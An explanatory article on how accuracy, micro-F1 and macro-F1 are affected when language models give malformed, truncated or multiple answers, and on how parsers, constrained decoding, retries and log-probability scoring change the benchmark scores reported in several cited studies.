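# How accuracy and F1 behave when language models give malformed or multiple answers

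## What accuracy and F1 assume about an answer

Accuracy and F1 are two common scores for systems that sort items into classes, such as spam and not spam, or answers A, B, C and D. Both come from work on classifiers, programs that choose one label from a fixed list for every item. Researchers now apply the same scores to large language models, which return text. The text may contain one clear label, but it may also stop halfway, name a label that is not on the list, or name two. Researchers have to decide how to count such responses before they can calculate accuracy or F1, and the decision can change the result a lot.

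### The scores

Take a test with two classes, positive and negative. A true positive (TP) is a positive item that the classifier labels positive, and a true negative (TN) is a negative item that it labels negative. A false positive (FP) is a negative item that it labels positive. A false negative (FN) is a positive item that it does not label positive. Accuracy is the share of items that the classifier gets right:

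accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Precision and recall concern the positive class only. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the positive items that it finds:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower number. The documentation for scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, gives it directly in counts:

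F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The formula for F1 does not include true negatives. F1 began in information retrieval, as *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) notes, and a search engine deserves little credit for the millions of irrelevant pages it leaves out.

With more than two classes, each class takes a turn as "positive" while all the others count as "negative", which yields one F1 per class. Macro-F1 is the plain mean of these scores over the C classes. Micro-F1 first adds up the counts over all classes and then applies the formula once:

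macro-F1 = (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class C) / C

micro-F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN)

In an example from scikit-learn's documentation for *classification_report*, five items have the correct labels 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 and the predictions 0, 0, 2, 2, 1. The per-class F1 scores are 0.67, 0 and 0.80, so macro-F1 is 0.49. The pooled counts are three true positives, two false positives and two false negatives, so micro-F1 is 6/10, or 0.60. Macro-F1 is lower because class 1 carries a third of the weight despite having only one item. The gap is smaller in a worked case from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), where 80 of 100 predictions are right. Micro-F1 is 80.0% and macro-F1 is 75.7%, because recall in one of the three classes is only 50%.

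"Macro-F1" has a second meaning. Some researchers average precision and recall over the classes first and then take the harmonic mean, as Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. On the five items above, that formula gives 0.53 instead of 0.49, and Opitz and Burst show that the gap can reach 0.5. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), Opitz checked 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, and found a formula for the metric in only 23.8% of them. One competing team had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers used the other macro-F1. Below, macro-F1 always means the mean of the per-class F1 scores.

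In the five-item example, micro-F1 and accuracy are both 3/5. They match because each wrong label enters the pooled counts twice, as a false positive for the class the classifier chose and as a false negative for the class it should have chosen. Opitz proves the equality from the fact that, summed over classes, there are as many predictions as correct labels. Micro precision and micro recall therefore have the same denominator, and both equal accuracy.

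So micro-F1 equals accuracy only when each item has exactly one prediction, drawn from the classes that the score covers. An item with no prediction adds a false negative but no false positive. An item with two predictions, one right and one wrong, adds a true positive and a false positive but no false negative. A second example in the scikit-learn documentation shows the effect of a missing prediction. Three items all belong to class 1, the predictions are 1, 1 and 0, and the score covers only classes 1, 2 and 3. Because 0 is not one of those classes, the third prediction adds no false positive, though the item still adds a false negative. Micro precision is 1.00, micro recall is 0.67 and micro-F1 is 0.80, while accuracy is 0.67.

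### From text to a prediction

An ordinary classifier is built to always satisfy the assumption. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, sorted 300 patient messages into four levels of care, from self-care to emergency referral. The classifiers they trained for the task gave a valid label for every message, but the language models they prompted failed to do so on up to 2.7% of messages, depending on the model and prompt.

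A language model therefore needs a parser (or extractor), a rule or a second model that turns its response into a prediction. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, write the parser as a function:

φ: V* → Y ∪ {⊥}

V* is the set of all possible output texts, Y is the set of allowed labels, and ⊥ means that the parser found no label. If a question has several correct answers, the parser has to return a set of labels, possibly empty, instead of a single label. Under Dwivedi and Soni's formulas, if the correct label of a news article is "World" and the parser returns ⊥, World gains one false negative and no other count changes. This contradicts their statement that a ⊥ adds a false positive and a false negative to every class.

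When a parser extracts the answer from a model's output, the score depends on both the model and the parser. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) ran two parsers over the same stored outputs of a small model on 50 security-log examples. The model's accuracy at naming the type of threat was 0% with the strict parser, which discarded every line that began "Threat Type:", and 76% with a more lenient one. Its accuracy at rating the severity of each threat was 58% with either parser, because both recognised that field's name. Fifty examples are too few to measure the model's ability precisely, but the 76-point difference came from the parsers, since the outputs were identical.

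Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, put this more generally. They write the score of model m on a benchmark as five nested steps:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the set of questions, P turns them into prompts, I runs the model, E extracts and scores the answers, and A combines the results into one number. A different choice at any step can change S while m stays the same. The audit found that none of its eight cybersecurity benchmarks was meant to test how well a model keeps to a format, so on those benchmarks a point lost over a misplaced label is a measurement error. In other settings, a misplaced label can be a real failure. For example, a clinic that routes messages by software cannot use a triage label that the software cannot find, even if the advice around it is sound.

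### What a parser has to deal with

A response is malformed if the parser in use recovers no valid prediction from it, whatever the cause. A different parser can often recover a valid prediction from the same response.

This is most obvious when the model gives the right answer in the wrong format. *MedVision* (2025), a benchmark of measurements on medical images, used a rule-based parser that accepted only answers inside a particular pair of tags. The parser rejected 7.8% of responses on detection tasks, 18.3% on tumour and lesion size, and 21.0% on angles and distances. Most of the rejected responses contained a complete answer in another format, such as plain text after the word "Answer". A typical long-winded response in Dwivedi and Soni explains that the article is about diplomatic relations before classifying it as World. A parser that requires the bare label returns ⊥ for this response,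 while one that searches the text for a label returns "World".

Truncated and empty responses are different, since there may be no answer for any parser to find. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) sorts the outputs of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, into twelve formats. Some depart from the standard format but still contain an answer. In others, which are classed as unreadable, the model reasons without end or produces only the marker that closes its reasoning. Berriche and colleagues saw two models return mostly empty outputs on one benchmark, while a third copied the placeholder from the answer template. An unfinished chain of thought often mentions several labels, and a lenient parser may extract one of them and report an answer that the model never gave.

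A response can be complete and legible but give a label that is not on the list, such as "mixed" when the choices are positive and negative. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, tested nine models on 34 classification tasks from political science and counted these labels as unusable, along with responses that failed to parse or had the wrong structure. With one item per prompt, the three problems together affected 95 of 147,825 outputs.

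Refusals and abstentions are harder to classify. An abstention is a readable response that declines to answer, but a parser can record it as such only if it has a label for abstentions. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions and told models to output ABSTAIN if no remaining option was valid. Models lost a point for choosing an option and nothing for abstaining, so ABSTAIN was the best available answer. Responses that did not qualify for scoring counted as neither choices nor abstentions. Qwen3-8B abstained in 89.0% of its qualifying responses, but only 76.9% of its responses qualified. By contrast, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark in which models imitate survey respondents, puts empty responses, broken data structures and responses without a valid option into a single category called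 "invalid/refused". That category alone doesn't show whether a model declined to answer or garbled its output.

Finally, a multi-answer output is a response that offers more than one candidate answer, whether or not it is also malformed. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles, gives the example of answering "A or C" to a multiple-choice question. The fact-checking study *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) treats conflicting labels as invalid. The parser in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps the last boxed answer that matches a label, on the grounds that a later answer should override an earlier one. A response with two conflicting boxed labels would therefore count as an ordinary prediction under the parser's rule but as invalid under the fact-checking study's rule.

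Contradictory answers may cause many of the failures that remain with a good parser. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked its parser by hand on 500 responses and found that it failed on only 1.3% of them, which is six or seven responses. It attributed 47% of the failures to several contradictory answers, 31% to answers buried in very long text and 22% to output such as endless repetition, but with so few failures these shares are rough at best. The paper calls the failures genuine faults of the models, yet leaves such responses out of its accuracy figures. That seems backwards, because there is a good case for counting failures that are the model's fault.

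A model can also give too few answers. On SecEval, one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, 927 questions require more than one choice, and the eight models with parseable output gave a single choice on 10.1% to 33.0% of them. A parseable answer can also differ from the model's own reasoning. *MindTopo* describes a response that counts three holes in an object and then enters 4 in the answer field. That output is wrong but not malformed, because the parser finds one valid prediction in the field.

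### Two models on the same 100 items

The treatment of malformed output matters more for comparisons when some models produce it more often than others, and a few models tend to produce most of it. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of how models judge cultural norms, 17 of 21 models gave no unparseable response on any of four tasks. In the fact-checking study, when models answered with codes on the FEVEROUS dataset, 0.10% of observations for a Qwen model included an invalid answer, compared with 13.97% for a Llama model.

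*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* points out that the share of valid outputs and the score on those outputs measure different things. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose two models take a test with 50 positive and 50 negative items. Model A gives a valid answer every time and gets 40 right in each class. Model B's output is malformed on 20 of the positives and 10 of the negatives. It correctly labels 27 of the remaining 30 positives and 36 of the remaining 40 negatives.

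| Model | Correct label | Output "positive" | Output "negative" | Malformed | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| A | negative | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| B | positive | 27 | 3 | 20 | 50 |
| B | negative | 4 | 36 | 10 | 50 |

Model A answers 80 of 100 items correctly and 20 incorrectly. Model B answers 63 correctly and 7 incorrectly, and gives malformed answers to the other 30. Model A has the higher accuracy if malformed answers count as wrong (80% against 63%), but model B does if they are excluded (90% against 80%).

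## Why models give unreadable answers, and what forcing a valid one changes

Model B's 30 malformed outputs might come from the model itself or from the settings used to run it. Some settings cut off a response before the answer appears, and others lead the model to write something that is not an answer.

The September 2026 audit by Berriche and colleagues traced many such cases. The team ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks totaling 48,662 questions. Two of the models were commercial, four were general models with downloadable weights, and four had extra training in cybersecurity. For each benchmark, the team reconstructed both the documented procedure and the one in the released code, kept the raw outputs, and changed one setting at a time where it could. The documentation left 36 of 72 settings (nine per benchmark) unspecified and contradicted the released code on another 8.

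The audit distinguishes re-scoring from re-generation. Re-scoring applies a different parser or metric to stored outputs, so any change in the score comes from the parser or metric. Re-generation runs the model again with a different prompt or setting. When a response stops before the answer, only re-generation can show what the model would have answered. Re-generated scores are less certain because a hosted model can change while keeping the same name, and sampled text varies by chance. The audit did not repeat its runs to measure that variation.

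Even re-generation could not isolate some causes. For these, the audit gives a "peer gap", the median score of the unaffected models minus the affected model's score. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the affected model would otherwise have scored like the others.

### Responses that end too early

A language model keeps writing until it produces an end marker, reaches a limit on tokens (words or pieces of words), or produces a stop sequence, a string at which the software halts generation. RedSage-Bench, one of the audited benchmarks, uses a newline as a stop sequence, which is reasonable for a model that answers with one letter on one line. But Qwen3.6 begins with a passage of reasoning that contains a newline, so the software halted it before it gave an answer, and Qwen3.6 scored 0.0%. When Berriche and colleagues ran it again without the stop sequence, it scored 85.9%.

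The stop sequence may not account for all 85.9 points. The second run also raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048 and removed the reasoning from the output before looking for an answer. Even without the newline stop sequence, Qwen3.6 might still have run out of tokens while reasoning under the old limit.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval because the service hosting it rejected all 2,189 requests, although the score looks like a result of truncation. SecEval allows five output tokens, enough for a few letters, but the service requires a limit of at least 16. The evaluation code stored the error messages as responses, and the parser found stray letters from A to D in them, a few of which happened to be correct. Reading a handful of the raw outputs would have revealed the problem. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

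Truncation was common in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, which limited two small models to 16 tokens per answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave 6,860 invalid responses on the FEVEROUS dataset, and 92.7% of them reached the limit. The share was 95.5% on FEVER and 99.0% on SciFact. A higher limit would not necessarily have made these responses valid, because many had already begun an explanation and the parser accepted only the exact label or code.

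### Prompts and sampling settings

The prompt for CyberMetric, another audited benchmark, ends with an instruction to answer in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Four of the ten models did not treat X as a placeholder. Across the 500 questions, Gemma-4 copied the X 404 times, and Primus-Merged continued the instructions 343 times instead of answering. Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 questions and Primus-Nemotron on 401. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, compared with a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models. The rejected outputs contained no answer that a better parser could have found.

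All four models gave valid answers after Berriche and colleagues replaced the placeholder with a clearer instruction. However, their standard setup also required locally run models to generate at least 50 tokens, which would prevent empty responses whatever the prompt. The placeholder may therefore not have been the only cause of the empty responses.

Sampling settings made a large difference on the same benchmark. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how much the less likely tokens are favoured. CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the released script sets no temperature and in effect decodes greedily. Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with greedy decoding and 57.2% with the documented settings. In the audit's example, the greedy response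 continued the prompt's instructions, while the sampled response began "ANSWER: A".

This 40-point gap reflects format much more than knowledge. Primus-Merged went from wrong to right on 237 questions and from right to wrong on 37. Primus-Nemotron gained 11.4 points, and the other eight models moved by 3 points or less. The two models that gained most were among the four that had trouble with the placeholder. Sampling probably helps most when a model's most likely continuation is not an answer, but it raised Foundation-Sec only from 1.0% to 2.8%.

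When a prompt suits a model badly, the parser can also record a valid prediction that the model never made. On one task in the SECURE benchmark, Primus-Merged replied to 950 of 1,072 questions with an explanation or a copy of the answer options. The parser took the first option letter in each response, which is A when the response copies the list. These outputs count as readable, so the failure does not show up in the parse rate (the share of items with a valid prediction). According to the audit, the gap between Primus-Merged and its peers was 48 points.

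Chat templates are another likely cause. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. If these markers are missing, a model trained with them may continue the question instead of answering it. The audit team used each model's own template in the standard setup but never varied the template alone, so the audit has no estimate of its effect.

### How often different models fail

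In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured parse failures for 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, and limited responses to 2,048 tokens. A parser then searched for that phrase. For seven of the models, the table shows the percentage of responses in which the parser found no answer. MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, CoQA asks questions about a passage, and the other three are mathematics tests.

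| Model | MMLU | GPQA | CoQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-2 135M | 97.6 | 97.8 | 47.8 | 40.6 | 68.2 | 70.0 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 83.0 | 41.4 | 6.3 | 54.1 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 25.2 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 18.5 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 50.0 |
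| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 80.0 |

Larger models usually fail less often, but Llama-3 70B failed on 92.1% of the MATH problems, compared with 18.5% for Llama-3 8B. A model's failure rate on one task is also a poor predictor of its rate on another. EuroLLM 1.7B failed on 94.1% of MMLU but only 6.3% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Harder questions tend to produce more failures. Some of these responses were probably cut off, because difficult problems need longer working and responses were limited to 2,048 tokens. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each failure adds 3.3 percentage points to the failure rate in the last column.

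How much parse failures lower accuracy depends on how many of the unreadable responses were correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a second language model grade every response for its meaning, and human graders agreed with that model on 97.5% of a sample. By this measure, parse failures lowered Llama-3 70B's accuracy on MATH by 71.5 points, so most of its unreadable responses were correct. Gemma-3 1B failed to give a readable answer on 93.3% of AIME 2024, but this lowered its accuracy by only 6.7 points, because it would have got most of those problems wrong in any format.

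The answer format also affects how often models give invalid responses, but not in a consistent direction. In the fact-verification study, models had to answer with either a one-letter code or the full label, such as "SUPPORTS". On FEVEROUS, Llama-3.1-8B gave an invalid response 9.3% of the time with codes and 5.0% with labels. On SciFact, the rates were 0.6% with codes and 3.9% with labels. Qwen3-8B almost never gave an invalid response with codes and never did with labels. These rates are per response, whereas the 13.97% quoted earlier for Llama on FEVEROUS is per pair of responses, with a pair counted as a failure if either response was invalid.

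The two formats also failed in different ways. On FEVEROUS, 63% of Llama's invalid label responses began with a clear label and then explained it. Only 18% of its invalid code responses began with a clear code or label, and even the study's more lenient parser rejected nearly three quarters of the invalid code responses.

### Constrained decoding

One way to prevent malformed output is to make it impossible. In constrained decoding, the software checks at every step which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is known as masking, and rescales the rest. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is:

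p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over the allowed tokens u, if t is allowed

p′(t) = 0 otherwise

Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives "The" a 90% probability of being its first word, B 4%, A 3%, C 2% and D 1%. If only the four letters are allowed, B rises to 40%, A to 30%, C to 20% and D to 10%, so greedy decoding returns B instead of "The". The prediction is valid, but the four letters had only 10% of the original probability between them, and the model might have given a different letter if it had finished the sentence starting with "The".

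Masking can also reverse a model's preference between two valid answers. Suppose the allowed answers are "yes" and "not sure". The model starts with "yes" 30% of the time and with "not" 50% of the time, but it follows "not" with "sure" only 10% of the time. Without masking, it writes "yes" in 30% of its responses and "not sure" in 5%, so "yes" makes up 86% of its valid answers. With masking, the first word must be "yes" or "not", so the probability of "yes" is 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%. The mask then allows only "sure" after "not", so the model answers "not sure" the other 62.5% of the time.

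Accuracy under constrained decoding therefore measures how well a model chooses when it can write only what the format allows. This is the right measurement for a product that will use the same constraint, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do without one. The parse rate is no longer informative, because the constraint keeps it close to 100%. Parsing can still fail if the format includes a long text field and the model reaches the token limit inside it. The model cannot abstain unless the format has a label for abstaining.

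Researchers disagree about whether constraints also make models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that format restrictions lowered performance on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats generally lowered it more. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to return a data structure with separate fields for its reasoning and its answer. It always filled in the answer first, so the reasoning came too late to help.

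*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical explanation for such losses. A format that permits only a final answer leaves the model no intermediate text for working out the problem. Its method lets the model reason freely and applies the constraint only to the parts that need a strict format. On symbolic reasoning tests, this method beat both fully constrained and unconstrained decoding by up to 10 percentage points.

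By contrast, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models*, found that constrained decoding raised accuracy by up to about 4 points, including on GSM8K. Their format allowed a chain of thought before the answer.

These results are compatible if most of the harm comes from losing the chain of thought. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found evidence for this using prompts without masking. Average accuracy on GSM8K was 43.1% when models were told to write only the final answer, and 73.6% when they could reason first and then give the answer in the same format. The higher figure matched accuracy with no format instruction. On MMLU, where many questions need less reasoning, the gap between the two prompts was only 2.6 points.

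Part of any gain from constrained decoding may come from answers that the parser would otherwise have missed. An experimenter can check this by comparing the two methods on the items where the unconstrained model also gave a readable answer. If the constraint helps only on the remaining items, it has improved the format but not the reasoning. Masking could still do some harm of its own, as the "not sure" example shows, but there is a strong case for letting the model reason before it gives the constrained answer.

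### Retries

A simpler approach is to run the model again whenever its output is malformed. Greedy decoding with the same prompt normally returns the same text, so retries need sampling or a new prompt.

If each attempt is independent and has a probability v of being valid, the chance of at least one valid output in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − v)^k

Three attempts give a valid answer 87.5% of the time when v = 0.5, but only 9% of the time when v = 0.03. Retries would probably have helped Primus-Merged on CyberMetric, where sampling often produced the right format, but they probably would not have helped Foundation-Sec.

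Retries preserve the relative probabilities of the model's valid answers, but masking may not. In the example with "yes" and "not sure", a model resampled until it gives a valid answer will answer "yes" 86% of the time. The score then measures how often the model's valid answers are right.

This can differ a lot from the model's score on a single attempt. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. The model always gives a valid answer to the easy ones and is right 90% of the time. On the hard ones, only 20% of its outputs are valid, and 30% of those are right.

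| Method | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One attempt, malformed outputs count as wrong | 48% |
| One attempt, malformed outputs dropped | 80% |
| Retries until every output is valid | 60% |

The score is highest when malformed outputs are dropped, because dropping them removes most of the hard questions. Retries bring those questions back but give the model several chances to produce a readable answer, so a score with retries should be reported with the number of attempts allowed and the parse rate on the first attempt. Whether to retry must depend only on the answer's format. If the software also retries after a valid but wrong answer, the score becomes the chance of being right at least once in several attempts.

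Some systems send the model an error message and ask it to correct its output. This is another kind of test, because the model has extra information and can change its answer as well as its format.

### Comparing the probabilities of the options

The third approach does not ask the model to write anything. The evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each option as the continuation of the prompt, and takes the most probable option as the prediction:

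prediction = the option c with the highest log P(c | prompt)

Taking logarithms keeps the options in the same order and turns the product of an option's small token probabilities into a sum. Longer options tend to get lower totals because every extra token makes the sum more negative. Some evaluators therefore divide by length, which can change which option scores highest, but this isn't necessary when the options are single letters.

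This method always yields exactly one prediction per question, so it meets the assumption behind accuracy and micro-F1. For single letters, it gives the same result as greedy constrained decoding with an immediate answer, because masking does not change which letter is most probable. Both methods also share a weakness, which is that the model must choose before reasoning, even if it would normally reason at length. Because the evaluator never sees a response, the score can't show whether the model would have answered, refused or rambled.

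Berriche and colleagues compared log-probability scoring with generated answers on two benchmarks, MMLU-CS, which has only 100 questions, and RedSage-Bench, which has 30,000. The figures are accuracy in percent for five of the eight open-weight models.

| Model | RedSage-Bench, generated | RedSage-Bench, log-probability | MMLU-CS, generated | MMLU-CS, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7 | 86.6 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
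| Qwen3.6 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 85.9 | 84.1 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 25.5 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 49.0 |

On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 40.9 points higher with log-probabilities than with generated answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 26.7 points lower. The newline problem does not explain these differences, because the generated answers came from runs without that stop sequence. On MMLU-CS, however, Qwen3.6 scored 23 points higher with log-probabilities. For the median model on RedSage-Bench, the two methods differed by only 2.8 points.

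The audit's standard setup, which generates new responses and has a language model grade them, gave both Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 an average of about 87% on RedSage-Bench. This is close to Gemma-4's log-probability score and to Qwen3.6's score for generated answers. Each model's lower score therefore seems to understate what it can do. That lower score came from generated answers for Gemma-4 and from log-probabilities for Qwen3.6.

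Even when the methods agree, the measurement may be poor. GPT-OSS scored about 26% with both, roughly what random guessing among four options would give, but it averaged about 85% under the standard setup.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 36 models and found that accuracy was much lower with log-probabilities. On MMLU, it averaged 39.9%, compared with 62.0% when models could reason before answering. They conclude that using log-probabilities holds back models' problem-solving ability. But missing reasoning probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because models told to write only the final answer still reached 59.4%. One possible cause of the gap is that these models rarely begin a reply with a bare option, which would make the probabilities at that point a poor guide to their eventual answer.

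Log-probability scoring is also unavailable for some of the models that people most want to compare. The audit had to leave out GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because their hosting services did not provide the necessary probabilities. A ranking that includes such models has to score them on generated text, and mixing the two methods could shift a model by as much as the 40.9 points seen for Gemma-4.

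## How an answer is extracted from the text

There are several ways to extract an answer from generated text, and they often disagree. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which vitamin the skin makes in sunlight. The options are A) vitamin C, B) vitamin D, C) vitamin E and D) vitamin K, so the correct answer is B. A model responds:

> At first glance A looks right, but the skin does not make vitamin C. Sunlight lets it make vitamin D. The answer is therefore B, and people who get little sun may lack vitamin D.

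A person can see at once that the model chose B, but common extractors give four different results.

| Extractor | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Checks whether the whole response is "B" | No match |
| Prefix match | Checks whether the response begins with "B" | No match |
| Fixed phrases | Looks for a letter directly after "Answer:", "answer is" and similar phrases | No match |
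| First letter | Takes the first A, B, C or D that stands alone | A |
| Last letter | Takes the last A, B, C or D that stands alone | D |
| Ordered list of patterns | Tries several patterns in turn | A |
| Second model | Reads the response and reports the chosen option | Probably B |
| Follow-up request | Has the model state its answer alone | Probably B |

### Exact match, prefix match and patterns

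Exact match gives credit only if the response is the correct answer and nothing else. Prefix match allows more text after the answer. Both compare the response with the correct answer, which is enough to compute accuracy. Macro-F1 also depends on which wrong class the model chose, so the software has to test the response against every option.

The released code for RedSage-Bench calculates both scores, plus a third that uses regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "the word 'Answer', a colon, then one letter from A to D". None of the three is the benchmark's official score. Berriche and colleagues applied all three to the same stored outputs. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the ten models.

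| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Regular expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged often gives the correct letter first and then keeps writing, so exact match rejects nearly all of its correct answers. Prefix match and regular expressions give scores within a point of each other for every model except GPT-OSS. This agreement is evidence only about this benchmark, where most models put the letter first. Prefix match would fail on any response that begins with reasoning.

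Evaluators often arrange regular expressions in order, from the clearest sign of an answer to the weakest. The audit by Berriche and colleagues includes an extractor of this kind. It takes the following steps until one succeeds, and it searches from the last line of the response upwards:

1. Find "Answer:" or "Final answer:" followed by a letter from A to D.
2. Find a line that consists of one such letter.
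3. Find a line that begins with one of the letters, unless a closing bracket comes next.
4. Find one of the letters standing alone anywhere.
5. If nothing has worked, return the last line.

The first two steps find nothing in the vitamin response. Step 3, as printed, checks only the first character of a line and whether a bracket follows, so it returns A for this response, which begins with "At". It would also return B for a line that begins with "Because". Step 4 converts the text to capitals before searching, so the ordinary word "a" counts as option A. The audit team used this extractor only for comparisons.

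Extractors can also differ in which part of the response they search. In one CTI-Bench task, the model has to produce a CVSS vector, a coded string that describes how severe a software vulnerability is. The prompt includes an instruction to put the vector on the last line, but the benchmark's code accepts the last vector anywhere in the response. For a similar task, AthenaBench searches only the last line.

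Berriche and colleagues applied the final-line rule and the more lenient rule to the same CTI-Bench outputs. The rules disagreed on 30.4% of the 7,142 outputs in which at least one of them found a vector. The disagreement rate was 0.0% for GPT-5.4 and 96.5% for Primus-Merged. In the audit's example, Primus-Merged gives the correct vector and then continues with unrelated text, so the final-line rule finds nothing. The final-line rule enforces the instruction in the prompt. The more lenient rule is better for measuring knowledge of vulnerabilities, although it may pick up a vector that the model mentioned but did not choose.

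### Missed answers and wrongly credited answers

An extractor can miss a correct answer, or it can give credit for an answer that the model never gave. These errors push accuracy in opposite directions:

measured accuracy = true accuracy − missed + wrongly credited

True accuracy here is the share of all items on which the model clearly gave the correct answer. The other two terms are also shares of all items.

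Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and gives no final answer to the other 20. A strict parser extracts 52 of the correct answers and 18 of the incorrect ones, so the parse rate is 70% and accuracy is 52%. A lenient parser extracts all 80 answers but also takes a stray letter from each of the 20 responses with no final answer. If a quarter of those letters are correct, the parse rate is 100% and accuracy is 65%. The model's true accuracy is 60%, so the strict parser's score is 8 points too low and the lenient parser's is 5 points too high. A higher parse rate therefore doesn't prove that a parser is better.

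In the security-log study, *When the Ruler is Broken*, the model scored 0% because the strict parser missed its answers. The parser searched for "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type", with a space instead of an underscore.

The lenient parser, which raised the score to 76%, accepted the space and also mapped detailed labels to broad categories, for example "sql injection - union" to "SQL INJECTION". Some of the 76 points may depend on this mapping. With the lenient parser, the model got every example right in ten categories and every example wrong in the other three, a pattern that could come from the mapping as well as from the model. The study did not measure how often the lenient parser credited a wrong label.

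Software can also find the right answer but mark it wrong because the comparison is too strict. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues separated parsing errors from comparison errors for their regular-expression parser. On multiple-choice tasks, the parser lowered the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 points. Parse failures accounted for 0.5 points, and the other 23.3 came from responses in which the parser found some text but the comparison with the correct answer went wrong. For example, "B) vitamin D" names the right option but is not identical to "B".

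For the smallest Llama-3 model, parse failures lowered the score by 2.6 points on the same tasks, while errors after parsing raised it by 1.7, leaving a net error of 0.9 points. An overall score can therefore be nearly right even when the extractor misreads many responses.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 medical benchmarks, loosens strict comparison by accepting the option's letter, its exact text, or both together. Its grader also removes leftover reasoning, ignores differences in capitals and punctuation, and tries to recognise negation, so that "not B" does not count as B. The team added this grader after early tests marked correct answers wrong because of their format. Most of the formatting problems came from small models and models with medical training, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer.

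### How extractors compare with human readers

Someone has to read the responses to find both kinds of error. For *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had four people read 1,000 responses from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The readers saw the question, the options and the response, but not the correct answer. They recorded which option the model had chosen, or that the response had no valid answer.

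The study compared their readings with those of two extractors. One was a list of 18 regular expressions, which the team had tuned on sample responses. The other was xFinder, a language model trained specifically to extract answers. *xFinder* (2024), which introduced the model, reported that its smallest version extracted 93.4% of answers correctly, compared with 74.4% for the regular expressions in the best existing evaluation framework.

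The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A value of 100 means perfect agreement. The last column shows how much the human readers agreed with one another.

| Prompt | Regular expressions | xFinder, 8 billion parameters | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reason first, then answer in a set format | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
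| Answer in a set format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

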